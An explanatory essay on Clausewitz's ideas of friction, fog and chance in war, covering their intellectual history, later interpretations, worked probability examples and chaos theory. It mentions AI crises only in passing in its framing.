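# Clausewitz on friction and the fog of war: why plans break, and whether the same should be expected in an AI crisis

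## What did Clausewitz mean by friction, fog and chance?

In military theory, friction is everything that makes a war differ from the plan for it. The term comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and spent most of his last twelve years writing the treatise *On War*. He used the term for danger, exhaustion, bad information, accident, and an army's resistance to its own commanders. Officers still use the idea, most often in the phrase "fog and friction". Since the 1990s, some American officers and analysts have predicted that sensors and computer networks would remove much of this friction. Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that it would persist. The argument also matters for laboratories and governments facing a dangerous AI system, because they too would have to act on old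 plans and on information they could not fully trust.

Clausewitz wrote about war from experience. He entered the Prussian army as a cadet at twelve and first saw combat at thirteen, against revolutionary France. According to Christopher Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, he spent five dull years on garrison duty educating himself, then entered the Institute for Young Officers in Berlin in 1801 and finished at the top of his class. The French captured him in 1806. In 1812, when Prussia agreed to supply a corps for Napoleon's invasion of Russia, he resigned his commission and served with the Russians instead. He was a major-general by thirty-eight. Bassford finds no support in this career for the older picture of Clausewitz as a lonely, embittered scholar, and traces much of that picture to letters written by his grieving widow.

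Clausewitz never finished *On War*. In a note that scholars date to 1830, he called the manuscript a mere collection of materials and counted only the first of its 125 chapters as finished. His widow, Marie von Brühl, published it from 1832 onward. He used "friction" in two senses, sometimes within a paragraph of each other, and did not live to sort them out.

### Lloyd, Bülow and the hope of certainty

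The military writers Clausewitz encountered in the Berlin lecture room hoped to make war a branch of natural science. Henry Lloyd (1720–1783), who held important field commands in the Austrian army during the Seven Years' War, thought this could be done by measuring terrain, march times, supply needs, and the geometry between an army and its bases. He believed that a general who mastered these data could open a campaign "with mathematical precision" and carry it on without ever having to strike a blow.

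Dietrich von Bülow (1757–1807), a trained officer with no experience of command, went further. In his *Pure and Applied Strategy* of 1804, he made the success of an operation depend largely on one angle. This is the angle at which two lines meet at the objective, each drawn from one end of the army's base, the stretch of country that supplies it. If the base is suitably placed and the angle is at least 90 degrees, he held, victory is as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. When the objective is straight ahead of the middle of the base, this means the base must be at least twice as wide as the distance the army has to advance. The calculation takes no account of the enemy, and would require an army marching 100 miles to have a base at least 200 miles wide.

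Clausewitz, then in his mid-twenties, attacked the rule in 1805 using Bülow's own examples. Some of the campaigns Bülow cited had succeeded even though their base failed his test, and others had been lost even though their base passed it. In *On War* Clausewitz dismissed results like Bülow's as "completely useless". The counter-examples were evidence that the angle does not decide campaigns, but Clausewitz still had to explain why a calculation that works on the map should fail on the ground. He got the start of an explanation from his teacher.

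Gerhard von Scharnhorst (1755–1813) taught officers in Hanover for most of fifteen years before he went to war, and he was good at both teaching and fighting. In 1794 he helped a garrison of 2,400 men hold the town of Menin, in what is now Belgium, against 20,000 French troops, then led part of the garrison out through the French lines at night. He moved to Prussian service in 1801 and took on remaking the Berlin institute, where Clausewitz became his disciple.

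Scharnhorst's first lectures there still presented the standard doctrine that theory should rid war of accident, although in the historian Peter Paret's reading, he had long since stopped believing it. Scharnhorst granted that sound theory could sometimes remove an accident, but he thought it more realistic, and better teaching, to use theory to prepare officers for surprise and help them exploit unforeseen events. Lloyd and Bülow, by contrast, wanted a method that would tell a commander what to do before the campaign began. On Paret's account, which Watts follows, Scharnhorst never fully settled the conflict between theory and war "as it actually is", and Clausewitz took up the problem from him.

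### From a complaint to a concept

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter of 29 September 1806 to Marie von Brühl, his future wife. He was in the field with the Prussian army and worried about its leadership. The army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. King Frederick William III accompanied his troops, the Duke of Brunswick held nominal command, and Prince Hohenlohe-Ingelfingen commanded half the army. Scharnhorst, one of the chiefs of staff, was meeting resistance to every bold use of Prussia's forces. Clausewitz wrote that a gifted man in that position is "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others".

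Fifteen days later Napoleon's forces shattered the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt, and in the peace settlement Prussia lost half its territory and population. Clausewitz wrote the letter before anyone knew the outcome, so it was not a diagnosis of the defeat, although it can look like one in hindsight. He was describing a much smaller problem that did not involve the enemy or luck, the resistance to sound decisions inside his own army.

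By 1811 he was lecturing at the Berlin war college. In a talk on detachments (small units that guard an army, disrupt the enemy or gather intelligence), he spoke of "the friction of the whole machinery" and gave it two causes. The first, already in the letter, was the many difficulties that keep an army from carrying out a precise plan precisely. The second, which was new, was "the numerous chance events, which touch everything". Friction was therefore no longer only a fault of organisation, which a king could reduce by dismissing a superfluous commander. It also came from things he could not control, such as the weather.

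The following April, shortly before he left for Russia, Clausewitz wrote an essay on war for the sixteen-year-old Prussian crown prince, whom he had been tutoring. He named eight sources of the "tremendous friction" that makes even simple plans hard to carry out. In plain words they are:

- too little knowledge of the enemy
- rumour, meaning reports from spies and distant observers
- doubt about the strength and position of one's own side
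- the tendency of troops, when they are uncertain, to exaggerate their own difficulties
- the gap between what one expected and what one finds
- an army that is always weaker in the field than on paper
- the trouble of keeping that army supplied
- the temptation to drop a well-considered plan once the sights of the battlefield are before one's eyes

Watts remarks that the list's entries overlap. The first four all concern what people know or think they know, and two of those concern their own army. Only numbers and supply are material things. Chance has no entry of its own, though it is prominent in the lecture. Paret considers the essay Clausewitz's first systematic treatment of friction. Bassford thinks the essay is on the whole a rather primitive and mostly tactical forerunner of *On War*, but that its idea of friction was already fairly well developed.

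### Real war and war on paper

In *On War*, Clausewitz makes the idea part of a larger argument, which begins with the bare concept of war: the use of force to make an enemy do one's will. That concept alone sets no limit on the force either side should use. Actual wars, however, never arise in isolation, do not consist of a single blow, and never produce final results. Armies also often stop fighting altogether, which the pure concept cannot explain. Clausewitz attributes these pauses partly to commanders' imperfect knowledge and partly to chance. He concludes that war resembles a game of cards more than any other human activity.

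War on paper is how a war would go if everything in a concept or plan worked as its author assumed. Clausewitz wrote that friction is the one concept that more or less corresponds to "the factors that distinguish real war from war ...". This is the broad sense of the word, which he also called "general friction".

The idea of friction gets its content from its particular sources, which an observer can look for one by one. If friction meant only "whatever makes plans fail", blaming a failure on it would explain nothing. In *On War*, Clausewitz gave four of these sources a chapter each (danger, physical exertion, information and friction), and in his concluding remarks he grouped all four under the heading of general friction.

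Clausewitz therefore lists friction as one of the ingredients of friction, which has confused readers ever since. The ingredient is friction in a narrow sense: the resistance to effective action that arises inside one's own forces because thousands of individuals have to work together. The word had this meaning in the letter of 1806. In an earlier chapter, on military genius, Clausewitz gave nearly the same list of four, but with chance in last place instead of friction. Watts argues that neither term can replace the other and that a full list needs both, and he builds his own longer lists of sources on that basis.

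An order that arrives late because two headquarters disagreed about it is an example of friction in the narrow sense, and a better staff might have prevented the delay. Chance covers events that no participant could foresee and that change the result. Watts takes the word to mean fortuitous events, as distinct from complete randomness. Such events can help as well as harm. Lloyd and Bülow saw chance as an impediment to remove, but Clausewitz came to see openings in it for a commander alert enough to use them. He warned against habitually choosing the course with the least uncertainty, writing that "there are times when the utmost daring is the height of wisdom."

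### The phrase "fog of war"

Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war", though most people now attribute it to him. Pien van der Hoeven (2024), in *Fog of war*, a column for the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, searched his works in German and found neither *Nebel des Krieges* nor *Kriegsnebel*. The attribution comes from two passages. In Book I, Clausewitz called war the realm of uncertainty and wrote that three quarters of the factors on which action rests lie in "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". In Book II, he wrote that all action takes place in "a kind of twilight", which, like fog or moonlight, makes things look grotesque and larger than they are.

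Even in Book I, the English word "fog" depends on the translator. Colonel J. J. Graham, whose 1873 version remained the standard for a century, translated *Nebel* there as "clouds". Michael Howard and Peter Paret translated it as "fog" in 1976, long after "fog of war" had become a common phrase. The English writers who spread the phrase cannot have found the word "fog" in Graham's version of that passage.

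Van der Hoeven credits Colonel Lonsdale Hale (1834–1914), a British officer and teacher, with making the phrase "fog of war" known. Hale lectured on "The Fog of War" at Aldershot on 24 March 1896, and meant by it commanders' frequent ignorance of the strength and position of both their enemies and their friends. *The Times* announced and reviewed the lecture, and Hale, who was the paper's military correspondent, went on using the phrase. athertonkd, in *Twilight Grotesques, Aftermath Innocents*, quotes him as contrasting how hard it is to get information in war with how easy it is in peacetime manoeuvres, which is close to Clausewitz's own contrast between real war and war on paper. Hale did not coin the words, since the poet McDonald Clarke had written of "the waving fog of war" in 1836, in verses on the Battle of Bunker Hill, apparently with gun smoke in mind. But Hale remains a good candidate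 for the source of the phrase's modern meaning and popularity.

Eugenia Kiesling, a historian at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued in *Military Review* (2001) that the phrase "fog of war" has changed how people read Clausewitz's theory. She counted four uses of "fog" in *On War* and at least thirteen of "friction". Two of the four refer to the weather, and the others are the passages about uncertainty and twilight. Clausewitz didn't use the metaphor in his chapter on intelligence, where it would have fit best. Elsewhere he compared the experienced soldier to an eye whose pupil widens in the dark until it can make out objects. Kiesling points out that the comparison wouldn't have worked with fog, because nothing enables one person to see through fog better than another.

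Kiesling objects mainly to the pair "fog and friction". Clausewitz counted bad information as a form of friction, and he treated even physical exertion chiefly as a strain on the mind. Readers who split the terms make friction physical, a matter of moving men and supplies, and fog mental, a matter of missing intelligence. In Kiesling's view, this makes command look easier than it is, because it leaves fear and exhaustion out of the mental side. The only mental difficulty left is a shortage of data, which is also the only one that technology might cure. Admiral William Owens had published a book called *Lifting the Fog of War* only the year before.

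Kiesling's reading of the text is sound on this point, and Watts had already come to a similar view by another route. He concluded that every source of friction he identified in *On War* comes down to something that affects people's ability to think clearly and act effectively. Kiesling also divides friction into the physical difficulties of moving and fighting armies and the pressures on the commander's mind, and she finds Clausewitz far less interested in the physical kind. This division is less convincing. The letter of 1806 fits neither heading well, because Clausewitz was complaining there about a headquarters in which too many people had a say.

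## How does friction make a simple plan fail?

In his chapter on friction, Clausewitz starts with a civilian journey. A traveller expects to cover the last two stages of his day's route before nightfall, a distance of four or five leagues on a main road, with hired horses that he changes at each post station. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or only bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the road gets worse and night falls. He is glad to reach the next station at all, though the lodgings there are miserable.

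A traveller could cope with any one of these troubles, but they also make one another worse. Clausewitz does not say so explicitly, but the wait for horses puts the man on the hilly road after dark, when a bad road slows him most. In *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, the former US Marine Corps officer Olivia Garard (2023) retells the story with an airline passenger. The aircraft leaves its previous airport late, arrives at a different gate and then needs maintenance. The airline eventually cancels the flight because the delays together have pushed the pilots past their permitted hours.

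Clausewitz wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Most of an army's tasks are simple, but thousands of frightened, tired and badly informed people have to carry them out. He explains the consequences in chapters 3 to 8 of Book I.

### What danger and exhaustion do to judgement

Clausewitz explains danger by describing a novice's approach to a battle. The novice first hears cannon in the distance. As he gets closer, shot strikes the ground around him, and he hurries to the hill where the commanding general stands with his staff. Shells burst there, someone he knows falls, and even the bravest people present lose some of their composure. He goes on to a divisional commander and then to a brigadier, who is known for his courage but stays behind a house or a tree. By the time the novice reaches the infantry, bullets are passing within an inch of his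 head.

This walk takes the novice through every level where someone has to understand and carry out an order. Clausewitz thinks that people at each level reason differently than they would at a desk, and that only an extraordinary person can still decide quickly the first time under fire. Half an hour of exposure dulls the effect, but ordinary people never become completely calm. In Book II, he adds that danger weighs even on a commander who is out of range, because he is responsible for everyone under him and can imagine what may happen to them.

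Exhaustion distorts judgment too. Clausewitz noticed that people who have lived through a setback take a gloomier view of it than people who only hear about it. Exhaustion also makes planning harder, because nobody can predict how much effort an army can make, which depends partly on who leads it. A long march in a plan may look like a measurement, but the planner is guessing that the army can complete it.

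Clausewitz adds in his concluding chapter that a young soldier tends to take unusual exhaustion as evidence that his leaders have blundered. He becomes distressed and thinks the whole operation is in trouble, though the march may be going exactly as planned. An army can therefore produce false information about itself even when the enemy does nothing to mislead it.

### False reports that agree with one another

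Clausewitz used "information" to mean everything an army knows about the enemy and the enemy's country. He wrote that much of it is contradictory, even more is false, and most is doubtful. He dismissed textbooks that told officers to trust only information that is certain, because officers get so little of it.

Contradictory reports prompt an officer to check them. An inexperienced officer is in more danger when reports agree, because each new one seems to confirm the last and adds detail, until he makes an urgent decision and soon discovers that all of them were lies, exaggerations or mistakes. Agreement would be good evidence if the people reporting erred independently, but frightened people tend to err in the same direction. Clausewitz called fear "a multiplier of lies and untruths" because he thought that everyone believes bad news more readily than good and exaggerates it a little when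 passing it on.

True information can also do harm. In his chapter on military genius, Clausewitz observes that facts reach a commander a few at a time and each correction unsettles him again, so he becomes less certain as he learns more. The new facts are seldom enough to overturn his plan, but they make him hesitate. What he sees in front of him also affects him more than what he worked out beforehand. Clausewitz even claims that no commander has ever begun an important undertaking without having to suppress new doubts. A sound plan can therefore fail because the people carrying it out stop believing in it.

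### An army made of individuals

Clausewitz writes that a battalion is made up of individual men, and even the least important of them can hold up the rest. In theory, discipline holds the men together under a zealous officer, and orders pass through the unit smoothly. Such delay is friction in the narrow sense. He thinks danger and exertion aggravate it so much that they may be regarded as its greatest causes.

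Most of the resistance a commander has to overcome comes from his own army. If the enemy holds out for four hours instead of two, Clausewitz writes, the commander-in-chief is in no more personal danger, but he has to deal with the effect of the extra two hours on his troops. While they fight with spirit, he needs little force of will. As their strength gives out, their fears and doubts reach him, and he has to find enough determination for all of them. Clausewitz was thinking less of disobedience than of a collapse of physical and moral strength, which can happen to soldiers who still want to obey.

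Chance does so much damage because this resistance is present throughout the army. Friction in a machine occurs at a few points, which an engineer can find and oil, whereas an accident at almost any point in an army can hold something up. Clausewitz's example is the weather. Rain turns a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours, so a battalion arrives late, and it softens the ground so that the cavalry cannot charge properly. Fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general.

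In Book II, Clausewitz says that the weather rarely decides a battle. The examples are consistent with this. The rain and fog in them add a few hours of delay and a few errors to an operation that already has other problems, but they do not defeat anyone outright.

Clausewitz compares acting in war to walking in water. Walking is the most natural of movements, and a man standing in water still has his strength and still knows how to walk, but he meets resistance at every step. Clausewitz writes that a good theorist is like a swimming teacher who demonstrates strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who has forgotten about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water teach only what people already know, which is how to walk.

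### The opponent's will

An army would suffer much of this even if its enemy did nothing. In Book II, Clausewitz adds that the enemy reacts, which Bülow's rule left out. Every measure in war provokes a response that depends on the particular opponent and moment. A theory covers only classes of cases, so it cannot predict that response. He concludes that this interaction by its nature "opposes anything like a regular plan".

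An opponent is also more dangerous to a plan than bad weather, because he can look for its weak point. If he learns that the plan depends on one bridge, he will target that bridge, whereas rain falls on the most important road only by chance.

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential military theorist, thought Clausewitz had missed an opportunity. Garard quotes notes Boyd made in his copy of *On War*, asking why a commander should not try to magnify the enemy's friction. She answers that friction is a condition that comes with fighting, so nobody can use it as a weapon. But she allows that an adversary may create situations with more danger, uncertainty and exhaustion. This concedes most of Boyd's point, and the rest of the disagreement is largely about words.

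Her stronger reply is that a commander who is unsure even about his own forces can hardly predict how a given blow will affect thinking in the enemy's headquarters. He has a better chance of reducing the friction on his own side.

### Why the difficulties add up

Clausewitz says that the difficulties "accumulate", but he gives little direct argument for this, and one might instead expect good and bad luck to even out over a long campaign. He also says that nobody who has not seen war can form an exact idea of the result, so most readers cannot check his claim.

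However, the surrounding chapters give reasons. Errors that fear causes in reports mostly exaggerate the danger, so they cancel out less than random errors would. The difficulties also make one another worse. Tired troops march slowly, which keeps them on the road and under fire longer, so they arrive more tired and frightened.

Plans also fail because late arrivals do harm that early ones do not make good, even if the two are equally common. Clausewitz does not spell this out. A plan usually requires a unit to be somewhere at a set time, and a battalion that arrives an hour late holds up everyone who depends on it, while one that arrives an hour early only has to wait. Good luck on the battlefield also tends to help only if someone acts on it. Someone has to notice a gap in the enemy's line and have troops free to send into it, whereas a late column does harm even if nobody acts.

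### A worked illustration

The following figures are the present author's own invention, since Clausewitz gives none. Suppose that a plan has thirty steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each has a 98% chance of doing so whatever happens to the others. The chance that all thirty succeed is 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Something goes wrong in nearly half of all attempts, even though an officer who inspected the steps one at a time would find little wrong with any of them. The same happens when units have to converge. If eight columns march to one place and each is punctual 90% of the time, all eight arrive on time in only about 43% of cases (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

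Both results assume that the failures are independent and that the plan has no slack, and either assumption could be wrong. Rain, for instance, tends to delay several columns at once. Suppose it rains heavily on one day in five, and each column is punctual 98% of the time on dry days but only 58% on wet ones. Each column is still punctual 90% of the time overall. The table compares this case with the independent one, and shows what happens if the commander can manage without one or two of the columns.

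| Columns the plan needs on time | Delays independent | Delays linked by rain |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 43% | 68% |
| At least seven | 81% | 81% |
| At least six | 96% | 85% |

When rain links the delays, the chance that every column arrives on time rises, because the delays are concentrated on a few days. But the chance that three or more columns are late also rises, from about 4% when the delays are independent to about 15%.

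If delays are independent, being able to do without one column nearly doubles the chance of success, and being able to do without two makes success almost certain. If delays are linked, the second spare column adds only about four percentage points, because on a wet day the commander is usually short of more than two. A planner who wrongly assumes independence will therefore rely too much on his reserves.

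Failures can also be linked because one causes the next. Suppose each of the thirty steps has a 98% chance of success only if the earlier steps have gone well. The chance that every step succeeds is still 55%, but once one fails, others are likely to follow, so more of the plan fails.

Time is a form of slack too. If the army can repeat any failed step once, with the same odds, the chance of completing all thirty steps rises to about 99%. In a war, though, the enemy can also use the extra time.

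Clausewitz would have distrusted the percentages. He criticised theorists for seeking fixed quantities when everything in war is undetermined, and no staff knows that a step will succeed 98% of the time. The arithmetic also leaves out fear and the enemy. But it shows that a plan can be unreliable without any serious error in it, which readers without experience of war find the hardest part of his argument to believe.

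### What reduces friction

Clausewitz compares the army to a machine and names only one oil that can reduce its friction, which is the army's habituation to war. Habit strengthens the body against exertion, the mind against danger, and judgement against first impressions. No general can give an army this habit at short notice.

Clausewitz thought peacetime manoeuvres were a weak substitute for experience of war, but that they still put an army ahead of one that had practised only mechanical drill. He wanted manoeuvres to include some of the causes of friction, so that officers would have to use their judgement. He argued that a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is half familiar with it. He wanted troops to practise enduring fatigue, more for the mind's sake than the body's, because a recruit who has been exhausted before is less likely to mistake exhaustion for a sign of disaster.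 He also advised states that had long been at peace to recruit foreign officers with experience of war, or to send some of their own officers to wars elsewhere. He thought even a few such people would influence their comrades.

Garard pairs habit with what Clausewitz called methodism, established routines that let troops act readily and precisely under pressure. These routines suit lower ranks better than higher ones. Clausewitz wrote that officers in the lower ranks have fewer ends and means to consider and can often see most of the facts for themselves. The demands on an officer's understanding grow with rank and are greatest for the commander-in-chief.

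A commander can also push through friction by determination, but this wears down the army. Clausewitz says a powerful will crushes the obstacles and "certainly the machine along with them". A general may drive a tired army through one more march and find that it can do much less the next day.

Clausewitz was most interested in the kind of determination he called resolution, which he defined as courage in the face of responsibility. It ends a commander's doubt when he lacks sufficient grounds for a decision and delay would be dangerous. He thought it came from a habit of thought in which a person sees that he must take a risk and fears wavering more than anything else. Some officers are resolute in a junior post but become indecisive when promoted, because they now see the harm a wrong decision could do and are in unfamiliar surroundings.

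Resolution is of little use to a commander who has misread the situation, so Clausewitz pairs it with *coup d'oeil*, French for a quick and accurate glance. Soldiers had used the term mainly for judging time and distance on a battlefield. Clausewitz widened it to mean quickly seeing a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long reflection. A commander needs this ability most when events have wrecked his plan, because he must then make a new one without the necessary facts or the time to collect them.

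Clausewitz also advises commanders, when in doubt, to keep to their first opinion until a clear conviction forces them to abandon it. This is reasonable if the commander formed his opinion calmly and the reports that now contradict it come from frightened people, because the advice then corrects for a known bias. It is bad advice if the first opinion was careless or the new reports are sound.

Clausewitz overstates his case when he promises that the commander's first conviction will prove true in the end. He is more careful in the chapter on genius, where he warns that strength of character can turn into obstinacy. He defines obstinacy as resisting other people's judgement out of a dislike of being contradicted, without any better conviction. He admits that this definition is of little practical help, and he is right, because an obstinate general will feel as sure of himself as a firm one.

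### Why no rule can replace judgement

A maxim about when to change one's mind can't show a general what the enemy is doing behind the hill, and Clausewitz thought no set of rules could. Rules cover kinds of situation, but a commander always faces a single case, shaped by his opponent's reaction and by facts he sees poorly. Courage and fear, which nobody can measure in advance, also matter. Clausewitz concluded that no theory could support a commander on every side, as scaffolding would.

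The need to decide quickly is another obstacle. An architect who wants to know how strong a pier must be can gather the data and apply a formula he hasn't memorized. A commander may have to decide at any moment, so Clausewitz wrote that his knowledge has to become part of him. Study can still help by examining the means and ends of war and testing ideas against history. It should educate the future commander's mind but not "accompany him to the field of battle".

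The historian Jon Sumida's *The Clausewitz Problem* (2009) bases its whole interpretation on this idea. Sumida argues that Clausewitz wrote *On War* to teach people how to exercise supreme command, though most readers take it as a description of what war is. In his reading, Clausewitz did not believe that any set of general statements could capture war. Experience had improved commanders' intuition during the Napoleonic Wars, and Clausewitz wanted a way to improve it in peacetime.

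In the method Sumida reconstructs, the student re-enacts decisions that real commanders made. The student begins with the facts historians can verify, but these are never enough, because the records leave out much of what made the decision hard. Clausewitz remarked that the doubts and conflicts behind great decisions disappear because people conceal them for political reasons or forget them once the work is done. The student therefore fills the gaps with informed guesses about things theory suggests, such as danger, unreliable information and accident. Sumida calls the result synthetic experience, and reflecting on it is supposed to improve the student's judgement. The student spends more time on why the decision was difficult than on whether it was right.

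On this reading, the chapters on friction list the pressures a student must imagine to understand what a past commander faced. Clausewitz's remarks on educating the mind strongly support this reading. Timothy McCranor's *On the Pedagogical Intent of Clausewitz's On War* (2018) adds some historical support. McCranor notes that Sumida had compared Clausewitz mainly with twentieth-century thinkers, and finds evidence that Friedrich Schleiermacher, a contemporary of Clausewitz, influenced the educational aim of *On War*.

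There are two objections to the stronger form of the view. First, Clausewitz says that an officer can never learn about friction from theory, and in his concluding chapter he recommends manoeuvres and foreigners with experience of war but does not mention historical study. Perhaps he had different pupils in mind, since manoeuvres train a whole army, while Sumida is concerned with its commander. Second, the friction chapters make claims about war, for example that people exaggerate their reports out of fear and that one man can delay a battalion. If those claims were false, an officer who trained his judgement on them would be worse prepared than before. So the book has to describe war reasonably well to train judgement in the way Sumida proposes.

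### Does friction make plans useless?

The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy goes back to a later Prussian general, Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote in his 1871 essay on strategy that one cannot be sure any operational plan will survive the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Clausewitz saw value in planning, though people sometimes take the saying to mean that it is a waste of time. He devoted the last of the eight books of *On War* to the plan of a war, but left it as sketches.

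Clausewitz says that when events make a plan worthless, the commander has to replace it. More often the plan is still usable, and the danger is that he loses confidence in it. A general needs to know about friction so that he can overcome it where possible and not expect more precision than it allows. Clausewitz had a low opinion of generals who were overawed by friction, and said many experienced generals were among them.

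The 55% in the worked illustration is the chance that every step goes as written, not the chance of winning. An army may win with two steps botched and a column missing, particularly if the enemy is having similar trouble. The figures are a reason to avoid plans with many necessary steps and no margin for error. Garard similarly ends by advising readers to keep things simple, because simple things are hard enough.

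Planning also helps a commander use the openings that chance provides. Clausewitz wrote that when a commander lacks knowledge, he has to rely on talent or on "the favour of fortune". He also pointed out, in discussing unfamiliar ground, that when a difficulty affects both sides, the commander who handles it better gains a great advantage. Fog that keeps a general from seeing the enemy may also hide his own advance. He can use such an opening only if he recognises it in time and still has troops without other orders, so his plan needs to keep some troops in reserve.

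## How can a small error change the outcome of a battle?

The thirty-step plan in the worked illustration could fail only if one of its steps failed. In some systems, though, a difference too small to notice at the start can grow until it determines the outcome, even when nothing goes wrong. These systems are nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. Watts counts nonlinearity as one of three basic sources of friction, along with human limits and scattered information.

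The historian Alan Beyerchen, in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), gives two conditions for a linear system. Its output must be proportional to its input, so doubling the cause doubles the effect, and the effect of two causes together must equal the sum of their separate effects. Squaring breaks both conditions. Doubling a number quadruples its square, and (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. The 2ab appears only when a and b are combined, so anyone who studies them separately and adds the results will miss it.

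Nonlinear systems aren't always unstable, and in some of them a large cause has hardly any effect.

### Causes too small to notice

In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that just three bodies attracting one another by gravity can move in ways that nobody can predict far ahead. His *Chance* (1908) gives three examples of small causes with large effects. A cone balanced on its point will certainly fall, but a breath of air determines which way. A difference of a tenth of a degree at one place may determine which district a cyclone devastates. On a roulette dial with a hundred red and black sections, changing the push by a thousandth can carry the needle from red to the next black.

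In all these cases, someone could know the laws of nature perfectly and still be unable to predict the result, because he knows the starting state only approximately. A small error in the starting state grows into a large error in the forecast. Poincaré used colliding gas molecules to show how fast this happens. If each collision multiplies a small deviation by A, then n collisions multiply it by Aⁿ. If A is 10, six collisions turn a deviation of a millionth of a unit into a deviation of one unit.

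Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules but is so sensitive to its starting state that its behaviour looks random. Watts takes an example from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who imagined an endlessly long pinball machine without flippers. The speed of the plunger determines the ball's whole path, but a slightly different speed eventually produces a different path. A forecaster can therefore predict a chaotic system for a while, though detailed weather forecasts may fail after about two weeks. Watts contrasts this with tossing a fair coin, where the chance of heads is 50% on every toss, whatever came before.

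### Two runs of one equation

A short equation called the logistic map shows how this happens:

x(n+1) = k·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, k is a constant between 1 and 4, and each result goes back into the equation to produce the next. For example, x can represent an animal population as a share of the largest possible one. The factor x(n) is there because more animals have more young, and the factor 1 − x(n) is there because crowding limits growth.

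Suppose k is 4 and the true starting value is 0.300, but an observer measures 0.301. The first step gives 4 × 0.300 × 0.700 = 0.8400 for the true value and 4 × 0.301 × 0.699 = 0.8416 for the measured one. The table continues both runs.

| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
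| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.8081 | 0.1809 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

For the first four steps, the observer would think his forecast was excellent. At the eighth step he expects 0.72 but finds 0.45, and by the tenth the forecast is useless, even though he calculated correctly and nothing disturbed the system.

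With k at 4, a small gap doubles at each step on average. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately therefore lets an observer predict only about ten more steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, a 2001 master's thesis by US Marine Corps officer William Vinyard, shows two runs of the equation that begin at 0.7 and differ only in about the sixteenth decimal place. They separate visibly between the fortieth and fiftieth steps.

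At other settings of the same equation, a small error dies out. With k at 2, both runs are at about 0.4997 after three steps and then settle at 0.5. With k at 3.2, the values eventually alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80. Watts notes that chaos sets in only when k is above about 3.57, which leaves roughly six-sevenths of the range from 1 to 4 orderly. Because the equation is nonlinear across that whole range, showing that a system is nonlinear is not enough to show that a small error matters in it. The system must also be shown to be in its sensitive range.

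### Clausewitz as a nonlinear thinker

Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before mathematicians had the vocabulary for it, though he does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. In his reading, *On War* frustrates people who want a predictive theory because Clausewitz saw that war does not allow one. He finds three sources of unpredictability in the book: interaction, friction and chance.

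An opponent reacts to whatever a commander does. Clausewitz compared war to a pair of wrestlers, and Beyerchen points out that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. Losses within an army also interact. Clausewitz wrote that a defeat affects the loser's spirits more than the winner's, and that this leads to further material losses, which lower morale again. He also stated that the scale of a victory grows faster than the size of the defeated army. This is Beyerchen's best evidence, because Clausewitz both denies that effects are proportional to their causes and describes the feedback that makes them disproportionate.

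The evidence from friction is weaker. Beyerchen takes Clausewitz to mean that tiny causes grow into large effects. He also likens friction to what information theory calls noise, which garbles orders on the way down and reports on the way up. The idea of a tiny decisive cause is old, and Wolfram Science's *History of chaos theory* illustrates it with the proverb about a kingdom lost for want of a nail. Beyerchen adds that nobody can calculate beforehand which nail on which shoe will matter. But in the passage he quotes, Clausewitz writes that countless minor incidents "combine to lower the general level of performance". That describes many small losses adding up, as in the thirty-step plan, and addition is linear. Clausewitz's remark that the least important soldier can delay the rest fits Beyerchen's reading better.

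Beyerchen borrows three kinds of chance from Poincaré. In the first, an event has so many small causes that only statistics can handle them, as with the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards. In the second, one small cause has effects that grow. Beyerchen finds this kind in Clausewitz's remark that results may depend on details known only to people who were there. In the third, two chains of events that an observer had treated as separate meet. Poincaré's example is a roofer who drops a tile on a passer-by. Clausewitz made a related complaint about theorists who studied one factor in isolation, since in war "all parts of the whole are interconnected".

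The best-known part of Beyerchen's argument concerns a sentence near the end of the first chapter of *On War*, where Clausewitz says that war combines violent passion, chance and political reason, and that a theory must stay balanced among them "like an object suspended between three magnets". A pendulum swinging over three equal magnets is now a standard demonstration of chaos. It darts among them before it settles, and nobody can repeat its path exactly. Beyerchen thinks Clausewitz may have seen the experiment, because Clausewitz attended a year of physics lectures by Paul Erman, who worked on electricity.

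Clausewitz's sentence gives little support to Beyerchen's comparison of war to a pendulum moving among magnets. The German word is *Anziehungspunkte*, "points of attraction", and the magnets come from the English translation. Beyerchen's own literal translation also has the theory of war floating among these points, yet he treats the pendulum's path as a picture of war itself. His case would be nearly as strong without the magnets, because the passage on defeat doesn't depend on them.

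### A battle on a computer

Computer models of combat sometimes showed a side doing worse after it received more troops. Three analysts at RAND, an American research institute, looked for chaos in a simulated battle that was simple enough for them to find out why (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*).

In the model, B(n) and R(n) are the numbers of Blue and Red troops after step n. Each side loses troops in proportion to the size of the other:

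B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

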